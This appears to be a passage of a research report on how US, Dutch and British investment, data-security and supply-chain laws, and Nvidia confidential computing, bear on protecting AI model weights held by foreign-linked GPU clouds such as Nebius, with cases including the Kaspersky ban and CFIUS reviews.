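Commerce's list of foreign adversaries includes China and Russia. Being subject to a foreign adversary's jurisdiction is enough to meet Commerce's test, regardless of ownership percentage. Commerce's regulations treat a foreign adversary's citizens as subject to its jurisdiction wherever they live, unless they are US citizens or permanent residents. This test is therefore broader than the Data Security Program's, under which a Russian citizen who lives in Amsterdam is not automatically a covered person.

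The weakness of the supply-chain power is that a customer may usually use a risky supplier lawfully until Commerce prohibits it. The Data Security Program, by contrast, sets rules in advance that every American business must follow.

### The Kaspersky ban

Commerce used this power to ban the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software in June 2024, nearly three years after the Justice Department referred the case in August 2021. Most of the reasoning in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) would also apply to a GPU cloud.

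The US Commerce Department concluded that Russia could order the Kaspersky group to help its intelligence services. Kaspersky sold its software in the United States through a Massachusetts company, which belonged to a British company with headquarters in Moscow. A Russian company held the rights to the software. Eugene Kaspersky, the founder, majority owner and chief executive, was a Russian citizen who lived in Russia. The group did not dispute that it had to comply with requests from the FSB, Russia's security service.

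Staff in Russia and other countries wrote the software's source code and maintained the lists it uses to recognize malware. Commerce reasoned that these engineers knew of weaknesses in the product and could build in new ones. Several thousand of the company's employees worked on the software, so restricting the American office's small share of the work would have made little difference.

**Kaspersky's access to customers' computers** made Russian influence over the company dangerous. Antivirus software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so it can reach everything on a computer. The Commerce Department feared that Kaspersky could copy files (including companies' intellectual property), install malware, or withhold updates from chosen customers. Without altering any code, it could also tell Russian hackers which computers had a particular flaw.

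A GPU provider's control plane has comparable power over customers' machines.

In its public reasoning, the Commerce Department relied on what Russia could make Kaspersky do. It did not need to prove that Kaspersky had already spied on these customers, and it considered the quality of the antivirus software irrelevant. A GPU provider under hostile jurisdiction therefore couldn't defend itself by showing that its cluster is reliable and that no customer has had a model stolen.

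#### Why Kaspersky's offers failed

Kaspersky offered to change its American operations and staffing and to add technical and operational safeguards. Commerce rejected all of these measures, individually and in combination, mainly because the American business would still depend on the foreign one, whose employees, including those in Russia, would keep their technical access.

Kaspersky also pointed to its internal rules on data. Commerce replied that the company's leaders could change those rules at any time and that its engineers could get around them by building flaws into the code. Storing North American customers' threat data in Switzerland did not solve the problem, because Russia could still reach the people who wrote the software.

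I think Commerce was right to reject Kaspersky's offers, because they did not address two of the U.S. government's main worries, an order to the parent company and malicious code in an update. A GPU cloud would fail for the same reason if it hired American support staff but still installed control-plane updates written by engineers under a hostile government.

The ban on new sales began on July 20, 2024, and the ban on updates for existing customers began on September 29. Customers had just over three months from the announcement to switch products. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024) confirms that the ban also covered Kaspersky's parent companies, subsidiaries and affiliates, so Kaspersky could not have avoided the ban by moving sales to another part of the group. It could still sell purely informational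 services such as security training.

Replacing a GPU cloud would be much harder for a developer than replacing antivirus software, because the developer would have to find thousands of chips elsewhere and move its data while training jobs were running. Developers should therefore prepare for such a ban before signing a contract.

### Both tests applied to three providers

This table assumes an American customer. The half-owned provider is a foreign company, for example one organized in Singapore.

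| Provider | Data Security Program, weights only | Data Security Program, bulk personal data | Commerce's supply-chain power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius | No restriction | No restriction unless the Attorney General designates it | Needs evidence of a current Russian tie or Russian-developed technology |
| Provider half-owned by a Chinese firm | No restriction | Restricted, or prohibited for genomic data | Commerce could impose conditions or a ban |
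| US provider with one support team in China | No restriction | Provider must keep readable data from the team; genomic data prohibited | Possible, but the legal argument is less clear |

#### Nebius

On the public evidence, Nebius is not a covered person. It is a Dutch company and says it has no operations left in Russia. The Volozh family trust holds most of the votes but only a small share of the company, and the automatic test for covered persons is based on ownership rather than votes. Even if the trust held a majority stake, Nebius would meet that test only if covered persons owned the trust's stake.

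Former Yandex engineers don't change this result. Under one of the regulation's examples, Russian citizens who live mainly in an EU country are not covered persons unless they work for a covered company or government or the Attorney General designates them. Having relatives in Russia doesn't affect their status.

The Attorney General could still designate Nebius because of its former corporate tie, since the regulation's words "to have been" mean that a completed sale doesn't remove that power. Nebius would have a good argument against designation because it has cut the tie. There is no public sign that the Justice Department has considered designating the company.

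Commerce's test leaves more room for argument. Nebius separated its Western business from the Russian one, roughly what Kaspersky would not do, so it has no Russian parent for the FSB to command. But Commerce could look at the citizenship of whoever controls the family trust, which Nebius's annual report does not give. It could also ask who wrote the software, because the test covers technology that someone under Russian jurisdiction "designed" or "developed", not just technology they supply today. Code that Yandex engineers wrote in Moscow might be covered if it still runs in Nebius's cloud. Nebius says it rebuilt the platform completely, but customers have both legal and technical reasons to ask for proof.

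Even if Commerce found such a tie, it would have to show an unacceptable risk. That would be much harder than in the Kaspersky case, where the founder, key engineers and software rights were all in Russia.

#### A provider half-owned by a Chinese firm

A Singaporean GPU cloud becomes a covered person once Chinese firms own 50% of it. At 49%, it isn't automatically covered unless another covered owner's stake brings the total to 50%. That one percentage point makes little practical difference to Chinese influence, so the threshold is a poor measure of safety for a developer worried about theft.

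If the provider is organized solely under US law, it is a US person and not automatically a covered person, even if the Chinese firm owns 50% of it. The program generally doesn't restrict deals between US persons, so the provider's American customers could store bulk data there. But the Chinese firm's investment may be a restricted deal if the provider has access to bulk personal data. The provider would then have to keep that data from the Chinese firm. A US business that makes restricted cloud deals must report them annually if covered persons own at least 25% of it.

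Having an American subsidiary doesn't protect a foreign company from the Commerce Department, which banned Kaspersky even though it had a Massachusetts company. Commerce could act against the half-owned provider even if its customers held only model weights.

#### A US provider with a support team in China

The engineers in this team are covered persons if they live in China and are not US persons. If they can access bulk personal data, their employment is a restricted transaction, even when the machines are in Missouri. The provider may then keep the team only if the provider follows CISA's security requirements. The engineers may not access bulk genomic data, even in encrypted form.

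The customer's contract with the provider is usually unrestricted because both are US persons, so the provider bears the legal duty. That duty depends on what the provider knows or should know. The final rule distinguishes a company that occasionally troubleshoots a platform at the customer's request from one that processes and handles the customer's data itself. A provider of bare machines might not know that a disk holds health records, but a managed service would find it harder to claim that it didn't know.

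If the team works for a Chinese subsidiary, the provider might try to use an exemption for routine business within a corporate group, which mentions customer support. But the exemption covers only "administrative or ancillary" operations, and repairing customers' servers is arguably the provider's main business. It also doesn't cover giving a subsidiary access to bulk data so that the subsidiary can comply with a Chinese intelligence demand.

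The rules are more lenient when a foreign provider employs the same team. In another of the rule's examples, an American company stores a genomic database with a foreign cloud that is not a covered person, and that cloud hires database managers who live in a country of concern. The rule restricts neither the storage contract nor the employment contracts, unless the parties are trying to evade it. A Dutch provider could therefore give engineers in Shanghai access that an American provider could not. For a customer that wants to keep its data from China, the engineers' location should matter more than the provider's nationality, but the program gives more weight to nationality.

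Commerce could argue that a Chinese team helps design or supply an American provider's service. The argument would be strongest if the team's engineers write control-plane code. Commerce has not publicly made a case like this against a GPU cloud. A separate law on staffing applies only to the Pentagon's own cloud systems.

### What changed for data centers in 2026

Commerce had planned supply-chain rules for data centers, but Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) reports that no draft had appeared by June 2026 and that it was unclear whether one would. In February, the administration paused limits on Chinese hardware for US data centers before a planned summit with China's president, according to Semafor's *Trump administration holds off on China tech curbs* (2026), which cites Reuters. The Standard's *Trump pauses China tech bans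 ahead of Xi summit* adds that the administration also shelved a ban on China Telecom's American operations. Commerce's legal power did not change, but its willingness to use that power seems to depend partly on diplomacy.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecom regulator, has been more active. In 2026 it proposed to stop carriers from connecting to data centers run by companies on its Covered List, which names equipment and services that pose an unacceptable security risk. The ban would also apply to facilities of carriers that foreign adversaries control, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes Limits on Section 214 Authority for Covered List* (2026). A half-owned GPU cloud that is neither on the list nor a carrier might fall outside the ban. The lawyer Peter Jeydel argues in *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept* that the FCC's rulemaking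 raises serious questions about the future of Commerce's supply-chain office.

The major cloud rule that Commerce issued in November is an export control aimed mainly at customers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a license for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another arms-embargoed country. The rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, makes it harder for a Chinese developer to rent American chips abroad, but does not stop an American developer from renting machines from a provider with Chinese owners.

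One part of the November rule favors American providers. Shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand now requires a license, but qualifying companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. A Dutch-owned provider building in Malaysia would therefore face a licensing requirement that an American competitor might avoid.

The Data Security Program continues to apply to data centers. In October 2026, WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* advised developers to check whether their vendors, employees or investors could give covered persons access to protected data. LexBlog noted near the end of 2025 that the Justice Department had not yet published an enforcement action under the program.

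Some states restrict foreign-owned data centers more than the federal government does. ArentFox Schiff's *From Server Farms to Security Concerns* describes a Florida law, in force since July 1, 2026, that forbids public electric utilities from knowingly serving large facilities that a "foreign entity of concern" owns or controls. The law presumes control at 25% of the votes or profits. A provider half-owned by a Chinese firm could therefore host an American company's weights under the Data Security Program but be unable to buy electricity from a public utility for a large Florida data center. Arkansas forbids certain foreign parties from controlling data centers at all.

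## When can CFIUS and other investment reviews examine a GPU cloud?

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can examine a GPU cloud when a foreign investor buys into an American business or acquires property near a sensitive site. It usually can't examine a foreign provider that builds its own American data center, or a contract for an American developer to rent foreign-owned machines, though foreign GPU clouds often enter the US market in these ways.

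CFIUS has nine members from federal departments and White House offices, with the Treasury Secretary as chair. It considers only whether a deal threatens US national security. It can clear a deal or impose conditions, but only the president can block one.

### Deals that CFIUS can review

Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026) describes three kinds of deal that CFIUS can review.

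CFIUS's oldest ground for review is a deal that could give a foreign investor control of a US business. Control means the power to decide important matters, such as selling the main assets or replacing senior managers, so there is no fixed ownership threshold. US Treasury's *Are “excepted investors” subject to CFIUS jurisdiction for control transactions?* confirms that even investors from the most trusted countries face review when they take control.

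Since a 2018 reform, CFIUS can also review some minority stakes in businesses that work with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The stake must give the investor more than shares, such as a board seat, access to non-public technical information or a say in how the business uses its technology or data.

A GPU cloud doesn't automatically belong to this group. ArentFox Schiff lists three ways for a data center to qualify: it shares a site with a submarine cable landing, it develops critical technology such as export-controlled hardware or AI systems, or it holds Americans' sensitive personal data. A provider that designs its own servers around controlled chips might qualify under the second, but one that only runs Nvidia's machines and stores other companies' models probably would not. A foreign fund could therefore buy 8% of the latter and take a board seat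 without CFIUS having jurisdiction, even if the provider held a frontier model's weights.

The third kind is a purchase or lease of land near certain military bases or in certain ports and airports. The nearest precedent for a data center is a cryptocurrency mine in Wyoming. MineOne, a company with Chinese majority owners, bought land within a mile of a nuclear missile base in 2022 and installed specialized computers there. It didn't tell CFIUS, which learned of the site from a public tip. In May 2024, President Biden ordered MineOne to sell the land.

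Most filings are voluntary. Companies must file only when a foreign government acquires a substantial interest in one of the sensitive businesses described above, or when such a business makes critical technology that would need an export license. Failing to file can cost $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is higher.

Skipping a voluntary filing also carries a risk, because CFIUS can review an unfiled deal at any time. In July 2025, President Trump ordered Suirui, a Hong Kong company, to give up Jupiter Systems, an American maker of audiovisual equipment that it had bought in February 2020 (MLex, 2026). Suirui missed the deadline, and a federal court put a receiver in charge of Jupiter's assets, according to Gibson Dunn's *Despite Entering Its “America First” Era, CFIUS Annual Report Illustrates Consistency* (2026). If the same thing happened to a GPU cloud, a court-appointed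 receiver could end up running the company that holds its customers' model weights.

CFIUS looks for unfiled deals but requests filings for few of them. In 2025 it examined 90 closely, opened formal inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine. Debevoise's *Key Takeaways from House Subcommittee Hearing on CFIUS* (2026) reports that CFIUS plans to expand this work and double its research team, focusing on experts in fields such as AI and semiconductors.

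### The steps of a review

The parties can start with a short declaration, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days, or with a full notice. A full notice can go through three stages:

1. CFIUS reviews the deal for up to 45 days, with a threat analysis from the Director of National Intelligence.
2. If concerns remain, it investigates for up to 45 more days, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances. Deals involving foreign government control or critical infrastructure go to this stage unless CFIUS finds that they will not harm national security.
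3. If it can't resolve the concerns, it can refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision publicly.

The maximum is therefore 120 days (45 + 45 + 15 + 15), but many cases take longer because the parties withdraw and refile to gain time.

Most deals pass CFIUS review. In 2025 CFIUS cleared 92 of 140 declarations, asked for a full notice in 36 cases and reached no conclusion in 11. It received 207 full notices and investigated 114 of them. In its annual review of 2025, CFIUS reports that it cleared 15 deals after signing mitigation agreements, which are binding promises to reduce a risk. The parties abandoned seven deals because CFIUS found no adequate remedy or they refused the one it offered. Presidents have blocked only 11 deals in the committee's history.

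Several of the conditions that CFIUS used in 2025 would suit a GPU cloud:

- only authorized people may enter certain systems or buildings;
- the business must separate its computer networks;
- it must get the government's agreement before moving stored data;
- a director or security officer approved by the government joins the company;
- the investor and the business may communicate only within set limits.

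In July 2026 CFIUS published a matrix of eight common risks, including "technology transfer" and "information security", with sample remedies. The remedies include source code reviews and vetting of outside vendors, which would help against malicious control-plane updates and careless support contractors. None of the eight categories mentions model weights, though the matrix's phrase "sensitive technology and/or know-how" is broad enough to include them.

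At the end of 2025 CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions, but it made 40 site visits that year, down from 79 in 2024. At that rate an average agreement would get a visit about once in six years, so customers have little reason to expect regular federal inspections of a data hall. A long government shutdown may explain part of the drop, and many agreements require outside auditors or monitors, so the number of visits understates the supervision.

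### Building a site instead of buying one

A greenfield investment creates a new business or site. The CFIUS regulations, as republished by CustomsMobile, give the example of a foreign company that sets up an American subsidiary, builds a plant, hires staff and buys the technology it needs. CFIUS can't review this investment as a takeover because the company has not acquired an existing US business, but it may still be able to review any land purchase.

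This rule produces odd results for GPU clouds:

| Deal | Can CFIUS review it? |
|---|---|
| Foreign company buys an American GPU cloud | Yes |
| Foreign fund buys a small stake with a board seat | Only if the business has sensitive technology, infrastructure or data |
| Foreign provider buys empty land and builds a data center | Only if the land is near a listed site or in a covered port |
| Foreign provider rents space in an American landlord's building | Usually not, unless the location is sensitive |
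| American developer rents machines from a foreign provider | No, because the developer only buys a service |

A developer's weights face the same owner and the same engineers whether the provider bought its data center or built it.

The gap looks small across the economy when measured by first-year spending. Gibson Dunn cites official figures showing that foreign investors spent $232.2 billion in 2025 to buy, establish or expand US businesses. New businesses and expansions accounted for $13.8 billion of that, or 6%. These figures count only the first year's spending, so they leave out later spending on projects such as a gigawatt campus, which takes several years to build.

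#### Nebius's Missouri campus

Nebius bought 398 acres in Independence from the developer NorthPoint in early December 2025, according to the business news site BeBeez. It bought land rather than a company and is building the data center itself, so on these facts CFIUS can't review the campus as a takeover. Nebius's Dutch nationality doesn't exempt it from CFIUS's review of land purchases, because the exemptions for trusted investors cover only Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

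CFIUS might be able to review the land itself. The Army's Lake City ammunition plant is in Independence, and National Law Review includes it among 40 installations that the Treasury proposed in July 2024 to add to one part of its list. CFIUS can review property within one mile of bases in that part. The Treasury finalized its changes that November and rejected a request to widen the one-mile boundary, according to *Definition of Military Installation and the List of Military Installations*.

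Nebius describes its campus as near Route 78 and Little Blue Parkway. The ammunition plant is also on Route 78, so the two properties could be close enough for CFIUS to have jurisdiction. That would depend on whether the plant is on the current list and how far apart the property boundaries are, which can be measured on a parcel map.

For some bases, CFIUS's real estate reviews cover land within 100 miles, and Whiteman Air Force Base is well within that distance of Independence. But US Treasury's *Are all real estate transactions covered* lists an exception for urbanized areas, which would probably apply to a site in greater Kansas City. That exception doesn't cover land within a mile of a listed base, so the ammunition plant matters more.

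No CFIUS filing about Nebius's campus in Independence, Missouri, is publicly known. The Missouri Department of Economic Development's *Nebius breaks ground on gigawatt-scale AI factory in Independence* quotes the governor and business groups welcoming the project but doesn't mention a security review. The omission is weak evidence that no review took place, because the law forbids CFIUS to reveal that companies have filed. Real-estate filings are voluntary, so Nebius could also have lawfully chosen not to file.

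Even if CFIUS reviewed the land, it would mainly consider what someone could observe or disrupt from it. It would have much less reason to ask who can log in to the servers.

#### Eigen AI

Nebius also bought an American company, Eigen AI, which makes software that runs trained models faster. On May 1, 2026, Nebius agreed to pay about $643 million in cash and shares for it. *Nebius to Acquire Eigen AI*, published by Paul, Weiss, a law firm that advised Nebius, describes Eigen as based in California. CFIUS could review the deal because Nebius took over an existing US business.

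The purchase closed on June 10. Nebius (2026) said it had received "the required regulatory approvals" but didn't name them. When Nebius (2026) announced the agreement, the only approval it named was antitrust clearance. No CFIUS filing is publicly known for this purchase either.

Nebius may have filed a declaration or nothing at all. The deal closed 40 days after signing, which is long enough for a 30-day declaration but probably too short for a full notice, unless the companies had filed before they signed. A filing would have been mandatory only if Eigen made technology that needed an export license, and ordinary optimization software for open models seems unlikely to need one.

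Nebius's purchase of Eigen matters to developers because Nebius planned to build Eigen's software into Token Factory, its hosted inference service, where the provider's code has to load the customer's weights. The purchase was a matter for CFIUS because a foreign company was taking over Eigen, and a review would not have tested Token Factory's security.

Nebius has also hired the core team of Clarifai, another American AI company, and licensed its inference technology. Hiring engineers is not an investment, and a license alone normally doesn't transfer control of a business. CFIUS could claim jurisdiction if the people, technology and contracts together amounted to a business, but jurisdiction is harder to establish over such deals than over an ordinary takeover.

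### Attempts to extend review since 2025

Congress learned about the greenfield gap from a case in Grand Forks, North Dakota, where a Chinese company bought land for a corn mill near an Air Force base. CFIUS concluded in 2022 that it couldn't review the purchase, although the Air Force considered the project a threat. Davis Polk's *Treasury issues proposed rule to expand CFIUS’s jurisdiction over real estate transactions* describes how the Treasury responded by adding bases to its list. This protects bases from threats nearby but does little about what a foreign owner does inside its own building.

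President Trump's America First Investment Policy, issued in February 2025, directs officials to consider wider authority over greenfield investments, which set up new operations, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026). As of late August 2026, the Congressional Research Service still listed new operations among the Chinese investments that some members of Congress think can escape review.

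The most direct proposal is a Senate bill that Bernie Moreno introduced in April 2025. It would bring new projects and investments in existing sites under CFIUS when they come from "foreign countries of concern", and require the parties to file a declaration (Congress.wiki, *PROTECT Act of 2025*, 2025). The Senate referred the bill to the banking committee, and it had not advanced eight months later.

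Other bills focus on land. A bill from John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, would widen review of land deals involving foreign adversaries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *CFIUS Expansion Bill Targets Foreign Adversary Purchases of US Agricultural Land*. The farm bill that the House passed in April 2026 would expand review of agricultural deals (Reed Smith, *National security meets the Farm Bill*, 2026). More relevant to GPU clouds, Ramzanali has proposed a federal law restricting foreign adversaries' ownership or control of American cloud providers.

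Moreno's bill would not normally cover a Dutch company's campus in Missouri. It would not normally cover Core42's site in Minneapolis either, since Core42's parent is Emirati. Both countries are US partners. The administration also wants to speed up reviews for such investors. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* that the Treasury expects to launch a fast track for frequent filers in 2027. The program would not change which deals CFIUS can review.

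### G42's stake in Cerebras

CFIUS's best-known case in AI computing involved Cerebras Systems, a Californian company that makes unusually large AI chips and runs them in data centers for customers. G42 owned a small stake in Cerebras but provided 83% of its revenue in 2023 and 87% in the first half of 2024. The two companies had also built AI supercomputers together in the United States.

In 2024 G42 agreed to buy another $335 million of Cerebras shares, and the companies voluntarily notified CFIUS. The committee has never published its concerns. US officials' existing worries about G42 and Huawei were an obvious reason for caution, since Cerebras had valuable chip designs and supplied US national laboratories.

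The companies then changed the deal so that G42 would receive only non-voting shares. They argued that the purchase no longer needed CFIUS's approval and asked to withdraw their notice. Their argument follows from the rules on minority stakes, under which an investor with no vote, board seat or access to technical secrets has neither control nor the extra rights that bring a small stake under review.

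The matter still delayed Cerebras's plans to list its shares, for which it had filed on September 30, 2024. On March 31, 2025, Cerebras announced that CFIUS had cleared the investment. In October 2025, days after raising $1.1 billion privately, it withdrew its application to list. It filed a new one in April 2026.

The restructuring removed G42's votes, which were the less important part of its influence. A customer that provides 87% of a company's revenue can demand a great deal by threatening to buy elsewhere, even without votes. CFIUS could examine the shares much more easily than this dependence, because it has no general power over sales contracts. Its clearance therefore gives a developer with model weights on Cerebras's machines some reassurance about G42's shareholding, but hardly any about its influence as a customer.

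### FOCI mitigation for classified work

Companies that want classified US contracts face a stricter system. They must disclose foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), and the Defense Department's security agency then decides which arrangement would keep the foreign owner from accessing classified information. Unlike CFIUS, the agency can act without a recent purchase, and it keeps checking for as long as the company holds its clearance.

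There are four main arrangements, from the mildest to the strictest:

| Arrangement | When it applies | What the foreign owner loses | What the owner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The owner has too few votes to choose a director | Access to classified information and any say over classified work | Its shares, votes and dividends |
| Security control agreement | The owner can have a director but doesn't control the company | Its director's involvement in classified matters; a cleared outside director joins the board | A board seat and a voice in ordinary business |
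| Special security agreement | The owner controls the company | Its board majority, since cleared outside directors must outnumber its own | Ownership, board seats and considerable influence on business |
| Proxy agreement | The owner controls the company and accepts near-complete separation | Almost all its voting power, which cleared US citizens exercise instead | Profits, and a veto over a few decisions such as a merger, a sale or bankruptcy |

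Under a special security agreement, the company may also need a separate government finding before it can work with the most secret material. A proxy agreement doesn't require this finding, because the owner has given up day-to-day influence. Lawyers sometimes use a voting trust, which works similarly but also transfers legal title to the shares.

If a Dutch-owned provider put its American subsidiary under a proxy agreement, the parent could no longer order the subsidiary to copy a customer's weights, and a foreign court would gain much less by serving an order on the parent. But the agreement alone wouldn't end the subsidiary's dependence on control-plane updates from abroad. Commerce rejected Kaspersky's offers partly because of this kind of dependence.

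The stricter arrangements deal with part of this problem by requiring plans for shared services, electronic communications and visits between the company and its owner. A GPU cloud that followed them closely would need its own American operations team and a way to inspect the parent's code before running it. That would be expensive, and a provider with only commercial customers is not required to do it.

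RAND points developers to guidelines on foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) at Security Level 4 (SL4). A large customer could write similar terms into its contract, but it would have to enforce them itself. A startup can't take away a provider's clearance as a government agency can, so its main remedy is usually to sue or to leave.

### Reviews in the Netherlands and Britain

A foreign buyer of Nebius would have to consider Dutch law as well as CFIUS, which could review the American part of the business. The general Dutch screening law, in force since June 2023, covers vital infrastructure, sensitive technology and companies that manage high-tech campuses. An older Dutch law covers telecoms and large data centers.

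The Chinese business outlet Yicai reports in *算力即控制权* (2026) that an investor must notify the Dutch government before acquiring 30% of the votes in a data center business with at least 50 MW of capacity. Dutch and other EU investors are not exempt. The government can attach conditions to the deal or forbid it. Nebius has a Dutch parent but has named no data centers in the Netherlands, so a sale of the parent might not meet the data center test. The Nexperia case shows that the government can also use emergency powers when its investment laws don't apply.

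Under Britain's National Security and Investment Act, which took effect in January 2022, investors must notify the government before taking more than 25% of a company in any of 17 sensitive fields. According to Yicai, this requirement currently covers data centers only if they serve certain public bodies, but the government plans to extend it to all data centers run by third parties within one or two years.

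British ministers can also call in deals that did not require notification, generally for up to five years after they close. In 2022 they used the act to make Nexperia sell a chip factory in Wales it had bought the year before. The act covers purchases of assets such as intellectual property and land, even land far from a military base, so a foreign provider buying land for a new British data center can be less sure of avoiding review than it would be in Missouri.

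Both countries' rules can also apply to domestic buyers, which makes sense for a GPU cloud because a local buyer can have foreign lenders or engineers. But the reviews still begin with a change in ownership or control, so neither government has a deal to examine if a provider moves its on-call team to another country without selling any shares.

### What a clearance proves

A CFIUS clearance means the committee found no unresolved threat to US national security from a particular deal. The deal may have been harmless, the parties may have accepted conditions, or other laws may already have dealt with the risk. Customers can't tell which, because CFIUS keeps the filing and its reasoning confidential.

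The clearance also becomes weaker evidence of security over time. CFIUS normally can't reopen a deal it has cleared unless a party made a material misstatement or seriously broke a mitigation agreement. The provider can rewrite its control plane, hire engineers in more countries and change support contractors without affecting the clearance. A new foreign investor might prompt another review, but that review would concern the new investment.

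CFIUS can learn things that no customer can, because it can draw on intelligence agencies and demand documents. If it had recently cleared the purchase of a whole provider, that would be useful evidence that American officials found no intolerable problem with the buyer. The clearance would be less useful to a French developer worried about the United States, because CFIUS protects American security and has no reason to keep a foreign company's model away from American agencies.

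The confidentiality rule binds the government, not the companies, so a provider can usually tell a customer about its own filing. The customer should ask which deal CFIUS reviewed, when, and whether a mitigation agreement is still in force. The access rules and latest outside audit under such an agreement would reveal far more about the safety of the weights than the clearance letter, though the provider may decline to share them because of the agreement's terms. A provider that built everything itself may have no filing to show, which is not a sign of evasion.

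## Can encryption make the provider's nationality irrelevant?

Encryption can make the provider's nationality almost irrelevant for a stored model, but not yet for a running one. The argument is that a provider that can't read the weights can't hand them over, whoever owns the company and whatever a court orders. Nvidia calls theft by the infrastructure's owner the biggest risk for companies that supply models, and it builds protection against this into its recent GPUs. This protection is fairly strong against an engineer who has only software access, but much weaker against someone who can open the server. A government may be able to order a provider to let government agents do that.

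### Where one model is readable

Take the trillion-parameter model from the copying example, which occupies 2 terabytes. The developer encrypts the file before uploading it to a rented server.

| Stage | Customer-held keys only | Confidential computing as well |
|---|---|---|
| In storage | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| On the way to the server | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| In the server's main memory | Readable | Encrypted |
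| Crossing from main memory to the GPU | Readable | Encrypted |
| In the GPU's memory and cores | Readable | Readable inside the GPU, which blocks the host's access |
| Crossing between GPUs | Readable | Encrypted on Blackwell chips, for up to eight GPUs |
| In a newly saved checkpoint | Encrypted, if the customer's software encrypts it before saving | The same |

While the weights are readable, software or people with access to the machine could copy them. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, list the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), the host's operating system, another customer on the same machine and anyone with physical access. The provider controls the hypervisor and the host's operating system, and decides who gets physical access.

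### Keys the provider never holds

Customer-held keys are encryption keys that the customer controls and the cloud provider does not possess. Many cloud providers also sell "customer-managed" keys, which are usually stored in the provider's own key service. The customer decides who may use such a key, but a provider under a secret order might still be able to use it.

If only the developer holds the keys, a government that seizes the disks gets an unreadable file, as does an owner who orders a copy or an engineer who makes one. To read it, they would have to get the key from the developer. The developer takes on a new risk, though, because it will lose the model if it loses the key.

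A GPU can't compute on an encrypted file, so the developer has to send the key to the server before it can run the model. On an ordinary server, an administrator could then take the key or the decrypted weights from memory. Customer-held keys therefore protect backups, idle models and data on stolen disks, but not a running job.

### How the developer checks a machine before sending the key

Confidential computing is meant to protect a job while it runs. The server's main processor runs the customer's software in a protected virtual machine and encrypts that machine's memory with keys that the host's operating system never receives. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs extend the protected area to the GPU.

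The developer can check the machine from a distance before trusting it with a key. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* and the company's technical paper describe roughly these steps:

1. During manufacturing, Nvidia fuses a private signing key into each GPU. No software on the server can read this key, so it gives the chip an identity that is hard to fake.
2. When the protected machine starts, the GPU and the software that drives it agree on a temporary key for the traffic between them.
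3. The processor and the GPU produce signed reports of the firmware and software they have loaded. This signed proof of what a machine is running is called attestation.
4. A verification service, such as the one Nvidia runs, compares the reports with a list of known good values.
5. If they match, a key server releases the model's decryption key into the protected machine. In Nvidia's reference design, the company that owns the model controls that key server.

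This design also shuts out the small management computer on each server, which normally gives technicians full access. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the GPU closes every path from that computer to customers' data and lets it see only basic health information. The GPU's debugging port is also off. Without these restrictions, a provider of bare machines would keep access through both the management computer and the debugging port.

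Attestation identifies the software on a machine but does not show that the software is harmless. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system, stresses that the hardware protects the environment and not the program running inside it. With hosted inference, the provider usually writes the program that loads the weights, so even a perfect attestation might confirm only that the provider's program is running. The developer needs to build that program itself or inspect it, and to refuse any later version it hasn't checked. On a managed cluster, it must also keep the provider's administrative tools out of the protected machine.

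### The cost in speed and scale

Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same eight-GPU Blackwell server with the protection on and off. The protection reduced inference throughput by about 1 to 3% with well-configured software. With unadapted standard software, the loss was 30 to 40%, mostly because the GPU sat idle while small pieces of data crossed the encrypted path. Training took 10 to 13% longer because the GPUs constantly exchange intermediate results, all of which must be encrypted. Nvidia's own tests on a newer Blackwell system found losses of 1 to 7.5% for inference. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company, so both sets of figures come from firms with a stake in the technology, but the figures agree fairly well.

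For a frontier model, size is a bigger obstacle than speed. A B200 GPU has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so eight of them hold

8 × 183 = 1,464 gigabytes,

which is too little for the 2-terabyte example. The developer could compress the weights to one byte per parameter, which would leave room for the data that the model needs while it answers. Otherwise it would have to split the model between servers. In protected mode, GPUs can't send data directly to the network card, so everything that crosses between servers takes a detour through both main processors. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows a job. The effect on a training run that spreads over thousands of GPUs could be severe.

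Confidential computing on Blackwell is therefore practical for running a model that fits on one server, but unproven for training a frontier model. According to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 system extends the protection to a whole rack with little loss of speed. On the older Hopper servers, the eight-GPU mode leaves traffic between GPUs unencrypted, so a customer should ask which generation it is renting.

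### When someone opens the server

Confidential computing still depends on trusting whoever houses the hardware. *AMD SEV-SNP* explains that this is usually the same company that runs the cloud software. AMD's design is meant to protect customers from the company's software, but it assumes the company will not physically attack the running chips.

Nvidia's position is slightly different: Nertney and Mandakolathur say the design should stop "basic" physical attacks, including devices that listen in on a server's memory, but not "sophisticated" ones. But Nvidia can't guarantee this alone. Thiergart and colleagues point out in the draft SL5 Standard that Blackwell's memory isolation and code checks depend on the main processor's protected environment, so an attacker who defeats the processor can undermine the GPU too. They also note that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

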